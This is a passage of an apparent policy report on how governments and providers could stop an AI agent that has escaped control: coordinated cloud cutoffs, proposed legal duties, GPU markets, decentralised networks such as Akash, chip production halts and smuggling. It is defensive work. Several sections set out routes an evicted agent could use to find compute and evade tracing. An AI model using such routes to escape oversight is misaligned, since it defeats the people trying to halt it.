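People still disagree about whether the June directive was a false alarm. Anthropic said the method Amazon had found revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It argued that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people on such evidence would essentially halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to everyone. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the model the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask.

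A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident and should have fixed the problem or paused access. The government never published its specific findings, so outsiders can't judge whether that criticism was right. Amazon was an investor in Anthropic, a seller of its models and a developer of competing ones. Its report may have been sincere, but a system for joint cutoffs would need a way to check warnings from companies with interests like these.

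If a warning sent to ten providers can take a company offline everywhere, criminals and competitors will try to forge one. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's. Human staff under pressure to act within minutes could make a similar mistake, so providers would need to agree in advance on how to verify a sender.

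### The Conficker precedent

The security industry has some experience of acting together. The Conficker worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, appeared in November 2008. Infected machines looked for instructions at internet addresses that the worm generated, so containing the worm required help from the companies that register those addresses. Perez describes how antivirus firms, registries and service providers joined a group convened by ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names.

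The group depended on goodwill. One participant later said that it "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because members would have left. A voluntary group of cloud providers would have the same difficulty. It would work best among large firms that already know each other, but a careful criminal would avoid those firms.

Conficker was also easier to isolate in that its machines depended on outside instructions. Blocking the addresses kept the worm's creators from giving new orders. An AI agent that holds its own weights can decide what to do next without contacting anyone. Blocking its communications might stop its copies from coordinating, but each copy could keep working.

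### What Perez would require by law

Perez argues that the law shouldn't rely on voluntary cooperation, especially when an agent depends on firms in several countries. None of the rules he surveyed provides for a halt at several sites at once, or makes the companies behind an agent help each other stop it. Besides the emergency orders to cloud providers described earlier, he proposes several duties:

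- Whoever controls a place where an agent can be halted would have to maintain the ability to halt it there. This would include the model's developer, the company using the agent and the cloud providers.
- Before anyone put an agent to work, there would have to be a plan for interrupting it that binds every company whose help a stop would need.
- Companies would have to check that a stop command is genuine and that the sender has the authority to give it. The agent must not be able to judge the command for itself or disable the mechanism that carries it out.

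The plan would do the most to speed up a joint cutoff. In the purchasing example from the first section, the company, its cloud provider and the model's developer would already know which machines and passwords the agent used, and whom to call. They could also rehearse the stop and find out, for example, that the developer's night staff can't suspend a customer.

But a thief running a stolen model wouldn't file a plan, and a filed plan would be out of date once the agent had copied itself to new machines. The duty to file a plan would help most with agents that legitimate companies run and lose control of, like those in the Hugging Face attack. Against thieves, the duty on cloud providers to maintain a working cutoff matters more, because it doesn't depend on the customer's honesty.

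Perez also considers who should be in charge. A single agency would need to be able to contact every company involved, coordinate the order of their actions, and verify that each had worked. Splitting the power between one agency that supervises developers and another that supervises cloud providers would make coordination harder. Perez's proposal would give the emergency power to whichever agency oversees the system, without naming a particular one. If an agent were spread over three countries, three agencies could still hold that power.

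Other proposals deal with evidence. Companies using high-risk AI systems in the EU must currently report a serious incident to the system's provider before they tell the authorities. Perez would have these companies tell both at once, and would give them access to the provider's testing records. If such a company submitted credible evidence, the regulator would have to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. Outside evaluators would have a legal right to inspect models and challenge a developer's findings. These changes would help regulators notice a problem earlier, but a process of written decisions is too slow to stop an agent that is already copying itself.

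In the rest of the plan, Perez assumes that some stops will fail. Equipment that an agent controls, such as an oven, would need a manual off switch that anyone present could use. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain a minimum service while an AI system was down, which should also make officials less reluctant to order a cutoff. Institutions would keep offline copies of essential records so that the agent couldn't reach them.

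The law could also delay actions that are hard to undo. A bank might hold certain transfers temporarily, and a storage company might keep deleted files recoverable. If provider B suspended an agent late, the bank could still cancel the payments the agent had made in the meantime. Perez would limit such delays to actions whose potential harm justifies the inconvenience, with exceptions where waiting would be dangerous.

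## Small GPU clouds, foreign providers and decentralised compute networks

An AI system that has lost its accounts with the largest cloud providers could try to rent machines from hundreds of smaller companies, from providers in other countries, or through marketplaces that no single firm runs. Whether it succeeds depends on how much computing power those sellers have and how quickly a new customer can get some.

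### How much the largest companies hold

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from Epoch AI's estimate of 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of all compute sold since 2022, and three quarters of that is its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*.

The other 29% includes Chinese companies, CoreWeave and SpaceX, so small owners hold much less than that. Epoch AI can't identify a significant minority of owners, and its count leaves out chips smuggled into China.

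Companies also don't rent out all the accelerators they own. Google and Meta use many of theirs to choose adverts and improve their own products, and Epoch AI notes that Meta has no cloud business. Revenue gives a better picture of the rental market than ownership does. The table shows third-quarter 2026 estimates by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, as reported in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) and ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026).

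| Company | Share of cloud infrastructure revenue |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 26% |
| Microsoft | 19% |
| Google | 16% |
| Oracle | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% |
| SpaceX/xAI | 3% |
| CoreWeave | 2% |
| Anthropic | 2% |
| Everyone else | About 24% |

These figures cover every kind of cloud service, and AI accounts for only about a third of the total. Anthropic, listed at 2%, rents nearly all its computers from other companies on the list, so it isn't an independent source of machines.

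GPU clouds took in $9 billion in the last quarter of 2025, more than three times as much as a year earlier, according to @IT's *ネオクラウドはなぜ「AWS、Azureとは別物」なのか？* (2026). That was about 8% of the $119 billion that TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* gives for the whole cloud market. CoreWeave alone took in more than $1.5 billion.

The number of sellers is growing too. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, knew of 124 GPU cloud providers in October 2024, 169 in March 2025 and 209 in November 2025. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) rated 84 of them, which by its own estimate make up 95% of the market by volume. If so, the other 125 firms share about 5%, and an investigator trying to reach every seller would spend most of the time on companies with very few machines.

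### When the seller doesn't control the machine

Aggregators collect offers from many GPU clouds and sell them through a single website, so a customer can rent an accelerator from a company that has never owned one. Nanos, Nishball and Patel complain in *Mithril/ML Foundry*, a review of one such company, that the company has no control over the reliability or security of the machines it offers.

As with any reseller, the GPU cloud may know only the aggregator's name, not the customer's, so whoever traces an attack to one of the cloud's machines has to contact the aggregator too. Until the aggregator closes the customer's account, the customer can use the same website to rent another machine from a different GPU cloud that doesn't know about the attack.

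Large companies also resell capacity. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft rents accelerators from GPU clouds and rents them out to its own customers. Microsoft can suspend one of those customers even though it doesn't own the hardware. If the GPU cloud acted on its own, it would be cutting off Microsoft, its tenant.

An owner may also have little control over a machine it has rented directly to a large customer. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that leading AI developers rent whole physical machines from GPU clouds and generally limit the operator to read-only access to their systems. This protects the developers' secrets, but a GPU cloud that wanted to stop one of these customers might have to cut the power or the network connection, much as a colocation landlord would.

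### Machines in other countries

A government can most easily order a cutoff when the machines are on its own territory. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins checked how many countries are in that position. They listed every region that six large cloud providers (AWS, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) offered in October 2023, and noted which Nvidia accelerators customers could rent in each.

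They found 187 regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately from mainland China. Only 101 of these, in 30 countries, offered accelerators useful for AI. The census included three generations of Nvidia chip: the V100 from 2017, the A100 from 2020 and the H100, then the newest.

| | Regions with AI accelerators | Regions with the A100 | Regions with the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 27 | 9 | 0 |
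| United States | 22 | 18 | 8 |
| The other 28 countries | 52 | 21 | 1 |

The only H100 region outside the United States was in the Netherlands. Thirteen countries had nothing newer than the V100, and the vast majority of countries had no region at all. If an AI system attacked a hospital in a country with no region, that country's government could not send an inspector to a local data centre and would have to ask a foreign government or company for help.

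The census is now three years old, and companies have built many data centres since. It left out TPUs and the smaller GPU clouds, and it counted regions but not the chips in each one, because providers treat those numbers as highly confidential. China's lead in regions therefore doesn't mean that it had more computing power. Experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed generally agreed that American regions probably held more chips of any given type.

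A cloud provider's home country matters as well as the location of its machines. The five largest owners of accelerators are all American, so a US government order to them could in principle affect machines in dozens of countries. However, Lehdonvirta and colleagues warn that enforcing one state's laws on computers abroad is difficult and that other states may contest it.

If a Chinese-owned cloud in Indonesia hosted an agent that robbed American banks, Indonesia would have power over the building and China over the company, but the United States would have power over neither. American officials could ask for help, or threaten the cloud's supply of chips, as the new US rule on remote access does.

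Many GPU clouds have an even stronger connection to one country. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* includes Telenor of Norway, Indosat of Indonesia, Naver of South Korea and Yotta of India. Some governments support local providers so that their country depends less on American companies. Those governments may be quick to help with an obvious fraud, but they would probably want to see the evidence before closing a local firm's account at Washington's request. The directory also lists Megaspeed, the Singapore company that US officials took two years to put on the Entity List.

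### How a decentralised compute network works

A decentralised compute network pools machines from many independent owners, with no single operator, and is meant to be hard for any one company to shut down. One of the best known is Akash, which Akash Network promotes as a place for "censorship-resistant inference".

Akash keeps its records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain together. Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* describes how a customer gets a machine:

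1. The customer pays a deposit and submits a description of the machine the job needs.
2. The blockchain records the order and opens it to bids for about five minutes.
3. Owners of suitable machines, which Akash calls providers, submit prices.
4. The customer accepts a bid, which creates a lease, and the job starts on that provider's machine.

The provider then receives the deposit a little at a time. If the money runs out, the provider may close the lease. If the customer stops early, they get back the unspent part.

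The listed steps for creating an order don't include an identity check. Customers can pay by credit card, which leaves a record with the card company, or with Akash's cryptocurrency, AKT, which they first convert into credits with a fixed dollar value. An AI agent that controlled some AKT could presumably place an order without a person's help.

Providers face few checks either. They register on the blockchain and publish what their machines can do. According to Akash Network's *Providers & Leases*, they have to lock up AKT only while they have active bids or leases, so a provider that leaves has no permanent deposit to lose. Some providers have passed a security audit, and customers can choose to use only those, but the audit doesn't cover the customers.

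This design makes it hard to exclude a customer. A provider can always turn off its own hardware, but the customer can post the same order again and another provider can accept it. Akash has no support desk that can suspend a customer everywhere. Participants could vote to change the software, but that is slow. For an upgrade in March 2026, voting took a week and the change took effect ten days later.

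Investigators who know which digital wallet an agent is using could look up every machine it has rented through that wallet, because the blockchain publicly records bids and active leases. AWS and Google don't publish such records for their customers. But the agent could make its rentals harder to trace by opening a new wallet for each machine.

Aethir, another network, rents out idle accelerators for cloud gaming and AI. Investors lock up its cryptocurrency, ATH, to support the accelerators. The network is less decentralised on the customer's side, because buyers have to fill in a form before renting. The form gives Aethir a name and contact details but doesn't prove the buyer's identity. Nanos, Nishball and Patel add in *Aethir* that the company has no independent security certificate that would let customers check who can access its machines.

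In June 2026 Aethir also started selling access through an API to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Own Your Mind's *Compute providers are climbing the stack* (2026) lists DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 among them. Aethir could presumably cut off these customers as easily as any other seller of hosted models could.

### How big the networks are

Akash is very small, with an average of 58 active providers offering 334 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, less than half as many GPUs as in the previous quarter. Customers were using 84 of them, according to TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*, which summarises a report by Messari, a cryptocurrency research firm. AMBCrypto (2026) later counted 61 providers and 217 available GPUs.

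Even if all 334 GPUs were H100s, they would have about 1/5,000 of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and many are probably weaker. When SemiAnalysis tested Akash for its 2025 ratings, it couldn't get an H100 or the newer H200. It then asked for an RTX 4090, a gaming card, and gave up after a few hours without receiving a bid. Nanos, Nishball and Patel concluded in *Akash Network* that the network was basically not ready for any workload.

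Akash's providers earned $253,250 from leases in the first quarter of 2026. Renting the 64 accelerators in the earlier example of an escaped agent would cost about $280,000 a quarter at $2 an hour each, more than the whole network earned. An agent that moved there would be Akash's biggest customer by far, and other users would notice the shortage of GPUs.

An agent's program needs much less computing power than its model and can run on ordinary processors. Akash had about 9,000 unused virtual processors (each a share of a physical one), and in March 2026 it launched a service that sets up an AI agent with one click. An agent could therefore keep its program on Akash, where closing an ordinary cloud account wouldn't stop it, and send requests to a model hosted elsewhere.

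### Why a large model needs a fast server

An RTX 4090 accelerator has 24 gigabytes of memory, so the one-terabyte model in the earlier example would need about 42 of these cards just to hold its weights. If each card were in a different home, each home would have a small slice of the model.

Models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token must pass through every slice of the model in order. If every trip between two homes takes 50 milliseconds, one token takes about two seconds. A 500-token answer, which is less than a page, would take nearly 18 minutes. The network could work on many answers at once, but each would still take as long.

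The accelerators inside a server sit centimetres apart, and the links between them are thousands of times faster than a home internet connection. A single server with eight large accelerators can hold the whole model and answer in seconds. A small GPU cloud with a few of these servers is therefore a much better refuge for a large model than thousands of home computers.

A small model can fit on one gaming card. One with 15 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) takes up about 15 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in one byte. In February 2026, Akash began testing a service that lets people rent out the cards in their homes, which would suit models of this size. An agent that had to switch to a small model would keep running but would probably be less capable.

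### Training over slow links

Training is harder to spread out, because after each step the machines have to average their corrections to every weight. For a model with 10 billion weights, at four bytes each, the corrections take up 40 gigabytes. A 400-gigabit-per-second link in a data centre can send them in 0.8 seconds, but a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection needs more than five minutes, and training takes many thousands of steps.

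DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, gets around much of this problem by having each site train by itself for many steps before sharing its corrections. If the sites share every 100 steps and shrink each correction to a quarter of its size, the one-gigabit connection needs 80 seconds per 100 steps, or 0.8 seconds a step, the same as the data-centre link. However, the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make the training less efficient.

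Prime Intellect, a company that also rents out GPUs, used this approach in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens of text. Up to 14 servers on three continents took part at once, with a total of 112 H100s. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, followed in 2026 and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its developers described its training as the largest run of its kind.

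A common rule of thumb estimates the operations in a training run as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For Covenant-72B that gives about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, around one two-hundredth of SB 1047's threshold of 10^26. Decentralised training has produced usable models, but it is far behind the leading developers. An AI system that had lost its data centres could perhaps adjust its existing weights with decentralised training, but it would struggle to train a much stronger successor.

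Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from a cluster's power use, network traffic and similar signs. Accuracy drops when the training run is split over several providers, and nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who are trying to hide their training.

### How far an evicted system could grow

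Whether cloud cutoffs work in a market like this depends mainly on how many accelerators the AI system needs. Some people think cutoffs can't work because there will always be another seller, and others think they work well enough because the remaining sellers don't have much to sell.

At $2 per accelerator-hour, GPU clouds' revenue of $9 billion a quarter would pay for about two million accelerators running around the clock. The real number could be quite different, since prices vary and some of the revenue comes from other services. SemiAnalysis says that over 90% of GPU rental volume is on long-term contracts, which would leave fewer than about 200,000 accelerators for short-term rental.

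An agent looking for 64 accelerators would need about 0.03% of them. It could rent the 64 as eight servers from eight different companies. There are more than 200 sellers, so the agent needs to find only a few that don't vet their customers.

Moving to another provider is also quick. In SemiAnalysis's tests, the typical GPU cloud took about 35 seconds to download a 15-billion-parameter model and 12 seconds to load it into an accelerator's memory. At the same download speed, a one-terabyte model would take about 40 minutes.

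Growing would be harder. An agent that wanted 10,000 accelerators would need at least 5% of the whole short-term supply, most of which other customers are already using. The alternative is a long-term contract, which normally requires paying 25% in advance. A year's rent for 10,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each is $175 million, so the agent would need about $44 million up front. Few GPU clouds have that many accelerators free, and one that did would want to know who was paying.

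Even if the agent somehow rented all 200,000, it would have less than an eighth of the computing power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. It could get more only from the hyperscalers and the biggest GPU clouds, which are also the companies that a government or a victim can contact most easily.

Shortages strengthen this limit. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in 2026 that the price of renting an H100 had risen 40% and that customers were rushing to secure capacity at both hyperscalers and GPU clouds. SemiAnalysis couldn't test 26 of the 85 providers it reviewed, some because they had sold out. An evicted agent would compete for the same machines as everyone else. If demand for AI fell and GPU clouds had idle GPUs, the agent could expand more easily, and the clouds would have a stronger financial reason not to ask who it was.

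## Halting shipments of AI chips

Every machine that an evicted AI system might rent contains accelerators, which only a few firms can make. If those firms stopped making them, the number of accelerators in the world would level off within months and then fall slowly as machines failed.

### Whose refusal would matter

A refusal to supply would have very different effects depending on which firm made it.

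| Who refuses | What the firm controls | Which accelerators would still appear |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | Those that chip factories make on machines they already own, for years |
| TSMC | Almost all advanced processors, and the packaging that joins them to memory | Those already finished, plus a few from other foundries, mainly in China |
| SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, acting together | High-bandwidth memory | Those that packagers can build from memory in stock |
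| Nvidia | Designs that supply over 60% of AI computing power | Google's, Amazon's, AMD's and Huawei's |

The Nvidia share comes from Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, and dates from January 2026.

A refusal by TSMC would restrict the supply of AI chips the most. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds no alternative to TSMC's advanced packaging at a similar scale or yield, so another foundry that managed to make a processor would still struggle to turn it into a finished accelerator. Customers refused by Nvidia could go to its competitors, but those companies would also need more production from TSMC.

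ASML's refusal to ship chipmaking equipment would take years to have much effect, but it would be harder to make up for than any other supplier's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests stricter limits on chipmaking equipment than on chips. Otherwise, a country could join the treaty, build up its chip factories, then withdraw and produce chips for years.

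None of these firms has an obvious commercial reason to stop. A halt would probably need an order from the government of Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea or the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten think halting production is feasible because so few factories and suppliers exist, but they consider only the technical side, not the legal and commercial obstacles, which are large. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. Spending on AI chips and data centres is close to $1 trillion a year, and a government that stopped deliveries would leave many half-built data centres without a use.

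Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, propose a worldwide "chip production moratorium". Rival states could check compliance with satellite images and electricity readings, since an advanced chip factory is too large and uses too much power to run in secret. They suggest that one state might impose the moratorium alone as a last resort. They see no technological hurdle to shutting down a factory verifiably.

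Checking that a working factory makes only permitted chips would take more effort, and they rate this as less ready. The same factories also make processors for phones and ordinary computers, so closing them would cut off supplies to much of the electronics industry. A government that wanted to stop only AI chips would need inspectors inside the factories.

### Chips already on the way

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total AI chip sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100 equivalents. Many of those chips weren't running yet. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to put delivered chips into paid use, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. The delay between sale and use may be longer, because chip makers may record a sale when a server builder takes the chips, before any cloud provider has them.

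About 16 million H100 equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if the average gap between sale and use was three months, or about 12 million if it was six months. The other 4 to 8 million would have been in transit, in storage or waiting for installation. Even 4 million is more than twice the number OpenAI was using in total.

Once buyers knew that no more chips were coming, they would presumably install the ones they already owned faster than usual. To keep these chips out of use, a government would have to stop server builders such as Dell and Supermicro from shipping, and prohibit data centres from switching on machines they had paid for.

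An advanced accelerator takes several months to make, so a foundry that refused all new orders today could still ship chips for a while as it finished those already in production. The government could order it to scrap the unfinished chips, at a heavy cost.

Advance warning would make a halt in chip shipments less effective. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects that states might stockpile compute if they saw a worldwide ban coming. A cloud provider that thought its supplier was about to stop shipping chips would have the same incentive to buy early.

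### The stock equation

How many accelerators remain after a halt is a matter of simple bookkeeping:

stock next year = stock this year − failures + deliveries

Suppose the same share of accelerators fails every year. Once deliveries stop, the stock decays exponentially:

K(t) = K0 × e^(−λt)

Here K0 is the stock when deliveries stop, t is the number of years since then, and λ (lambda) is the failure rate. If 9% of accelerators fail in a year, λ is the natural logarithm of 1/0.91, or about 0.094.

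Algorithms also keep improving, so training needs less compute. If they become three times as efficient in a year, the 91 accelerators left from an original 100 can do work that would have needed 273 the year before. The table compares the original 100 units with a stock that doubles every year because deliveries continue.

| Years since the halt | Accelerators left | Stock if deliveries had continued | Work the remaining accelerators can do, in units of the starting year |
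|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 91 | 200 | 273 |
| 2 | 83 | 400 | 745 |
| 5 | 62 | 3,200 | About 15,200 |

After one year of the halt, there are less than half as many accelerators as there would have been without it, but AI developers can still do more than they could when it began. Algorithms need to improve by only about 10% a year to cancel out a 9% loss.

The 9% failure rate is an assumption, and the real rate depends on how hard people run the chips and whether anyone repairs them. The exact rate makes little difference over a single year. If 20 of 100 accelerators failed instead, the remaining 80 would do the work of 240.

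### The same sums with estimates for 2025 and 2026

The world's stock of AI compute has been more than doubling each year. According to Epoch AI, it tripled in 2025, and Epoch data published in November 2026 show capacity growing 2.6 times in a year. The next table uses the 2.6 rate and gives figures in millions of H100 equivalents. It assumes that sales stopped on 1 January 2026 and that owners installed everything they had already bought.

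| End of | With the halt | Without it | With the halt, if algorithms improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2026 | 18 | 52 | 55 |
| 2027 | 17 | 135 | 149 |

The figure of 135 million depends on spending continuing to grow, which Epoch AI doesn't take for granted after 2026. If spending does keep growing, the halt would leave the world with about an eighth of the accelerators it would otherwise have had by the end of 2027.

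However, the 18 million accelerators in use at the end of 2026 would be more than the 16 million running when the halt began, because owners would have installed the other 4 million. At a loss of 9% a year, the number in use wouldn't fall back to 16 million until the spring of 2028. If the factories had also finished and sold another 5 million, about the next three months' sales, that wouldn't happen until the autumn of 2030.

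The threefold improvement in algorithms is the lowest of the estimates that Barnett collects, which run from 3 to 60 times a year. Combined with hardware growth of 2.6 times, it would multiply AI developers' effective computing power by 7.8 each year, or about three doublings. A halt would reduce this to about one and a half doublings. At the top of Barnett's range, a halt would reduce 7.3 doublings a year to 5.9. A halt would therefore remove between about a fifth and about half of annual progress, depending on how fast algorithms improve, which remains uncertain.

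These sums are too simple because they treat chips and algorithms as interchangeable. The estimates measure how much less compute it takes to train a model to a given level, and the compute needed to run the model may not fall at the same rate. The sums also assume that algorithms would improve as fast as before. Researchers test new ideas by running experiments on accelerators, so progress might slow if they couldn't get more. Nobody can check this, because compute has grown throughout the period the estimates cover.

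The value of a halt depends on how much it slows algorithmic progress. Barnett and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a moratorium on chip production might delay dangerous AI by decades, even if governments didn't restrict research on algorithms. They cited forecasts that AI compute would grow a hundredfold by 2030. But if algorithms improved threefold a year, they would make up for the loss of that growth in just over four years. A halt would therefore cause a delay of decades only if algorithmic progress slowed drastically when compute stopped growing, or if dangerous AI needs vastly more compute than anyone has now.

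Barnett was less optimistic a year later. He wrote that governments would probably need some restrictions on AI research to hold back AI for more than a few months, which fits the numbers better than his earlier view.

A leading developer could also keep growing for a while by outbidding other users for accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year. Google and Meta own about a third of all accelerators and might not rent them out, but OpenAI and Anthropic could still triple their compute by outbidding everyone else. That would keep them growing at nearly the usual pace for most of a year. University laboratories and small companies would run short of compute long before OpenAI did.

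### Export controls on China

No government has halted shipments of AI chips to all buyers. The closest test is the series of US controls on sales to China. China's stock of chips kept growing under those controls, so they tested only a partial halt.

The United States put Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, on its Entity List in 2019. In October 2022 it restricted exports of all advanced accelerators to China, and in October 2023 it tightened the rules. Nvidia responded to both changes by designing weaker chips that it could still sell to Chinese customers. After the 2022 rule it introduced the A800 and H800, and Epoch AI estimates that sales reached about 66,000 H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2023. The 2023 rule banned both chips, and Nvidia replaced them with the H20. It sold about 21,000 H100 equivalents of the H20 in the first quarter of 2024 and 49,000 in the last.

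The 2023 rule cut this supply by about two thirds at first, but H20 sales had made up much of the loss within a year. To actually halt shipments, a government would have to ban all accelerators, because designers can work around a performance limit.

A halt that depends on one government's policy can end whenever that policy changes. In April 2025 the US extended its export licence requirement to the H20, after China had imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. The US lifted the restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports. Nvidia later prepared to sell the more powerful H200 in China. By April 2026 the export controls had loosened on paper, though in November the US tightened its rules on renting chips remotely.

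Huawei also makes AI chips, called Ascend. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Huawei's output rose from about 180,000 H100 equivalents in 2024 to 530,000 in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute by early 2026, at least on paper specifications.

Huawei's apparent escape from the controls depended on the same few suppliers that everyone else used. Until the US tightened the relevant rules, it got processors from TSMC and imported its high-bandwidth memory. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at only 200,000 chips, while You and colleagues estimated about 800,000. They suspect that the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. If so, those chips were about a quarter of Huawei's total output.

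IFP's *Emerging Technology* argues that Chinese firms can't produce accelerators in large numbers because the US and its allies restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. IFP is a Washington think tank that favours the controls, but the evidence so far is consistent with its argument. Since 2022 only about 10% of the world's AI compute has gone to China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's large new data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's biggest.

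*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that countries could eventually build their own chip industries, and a supply halt would then no longer work against them. Export controls give them a reason to try. China is also 2.7 times as exposed as the US to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain, according to an estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

The controls have limited China's compute, but its developers are still competing. Epoch AI describes DeepSeek's models as not too far behind the leading ones in quality. This suggests that a developer with much less hardware than its rivals can stay fairly close to them, although the evidence is imperfect because Chinese companies also rented chips abroad, as INF Tech did in Indonesia.

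### Smuggling

Some buyers got the banned chips anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's stock but roughly a third of China's.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. It added up the chips that had left legal supply chains according to indictments and news investigations, then scaled up the total to allow for undetected cases. It also multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the quantity each seemed to handle. The middle estimates were 530,000 and 700,000 respectively, which are reassuringly close. The main weakness is the assumed share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%, with a middle value of 25% based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

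The known cases vary enormously in size:

- US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company, which passed much of it on to China. Epoch AI counts this as about 141,000 H100 equivalents.
- A broker arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. It was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia's staff, who wanted to check the installation. Epoch AI lists the order's 2,400 chips among its smuggling cases.
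- One college student dealt in six chips.

One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. The escaped agent in the earlier example needs only 64, so someone buying for it would be a small customer.

Smuggling could defeat a refusal to supply AI chips to one country or company, but after a worldwide halt in shipments it could only redistribute existing chips. Smugglers get around export controls by moving chips from countries where they are legal to countries where they aren't, which works only while the legal countries receive new supplies. After a worldwide halt, smugglers would have to buy chips from people who were using them, presumably at much higher prices, or steal them.

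### Tracking chips

A government can't stop deliveries to a forbidden buyer unless it knows where the chips go. Ansari points out that US export controls assume somebody can check who uses a chip after its sale and detect whether it was diverted through another country. The controls provide no way to do either.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Officials would record each shipment, count the chips before and after transit, and share suspicions with allies. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new accelerator from the factory through testing and packaging to an approved data centre. Barnett and colleagues see no technological barrier to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors, but they think hardware that lets a chip report its own location is far from ready.

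Finding the chips that companies have already sold is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten go through Epoch AI's records for 20.2 million frontier AI chips:

- Epoch AI could link 15.7 million to the company that owned them.
- It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners.
- The other 3.4 million belonged to a mixture of small companies and unknown owners.
- It had identified the actual buildings for only 15% of the total.

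Epoch AI works from public sources and concentrates on large sites, so a government with access to sales records and informants could find more. But satellites can reliably spot a data centre, mainly by its cooling equipment, only if it draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites start to look like ordinary buildings. The agent's eight servers would draw less than a hundredth of the power needed for reliable detection.

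Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous AI comes to need less compute, finding hidden chips will be the first part of an international agreement to become impractical. Sellers add to this problem whenever they ship an AI chip without recording it. Barnett and colleagues therefore want international tracking of chips to begin soon, whether or not anyone plans a halt.

### What a halt slows and what it leaves running

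A halt would most affect training runs that need more accelerators than any developer has yet assembled. According to Barnett, a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 accelerators to train but only a few to run. The stock of accelerators at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 200 clusters of 100,000 H100s, so developers could go on training models at today's scale. They could also get four times as much training compute from the same cluster by running it for a year instead of three months, which is about how much the largest training runs have been growing each year.

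| Activity | After a halt |
|---|---|
| Training on a much larger cluster than any that exists | Stops, unless a developer can combine existing clusters |
| Training at today's scale | Continues, at a higher price |
| Serving more users | Slows as spare accelerators run out |
| Running an existing model | Continues |
| Making algorithms more efficient | Continues, perhaps more slowly |
| An escaped agent on 64 accelerators | Continues, but has trouble growing |

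A halt could affect AI agents more than one would expect from the number of accelerators alone. Agents depend on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips as well as its speed. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips are better suited to the work. A halt would end that improvement too. Companies planning to deploy millions more agents would have to wait for more efficient models or divert accelerators from other uses.

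Scarcity could also make a cutoff by the agent's cloud provider more effective, since the evicted agent would find fewer idle accelerators to rent. A halt couldn't replace a cutoff, however. Higher prices would also tempt some small providers to rent to anyone who could pay.

The effect of a halt depends heavily on its timing. A halt at the start of 2025 would have frozen the stock of AI chips at about 7 million H100 equivalents, compared with about 20 million by the end of that year. A halt at the end of 2026 would freeze it at about 52 million.

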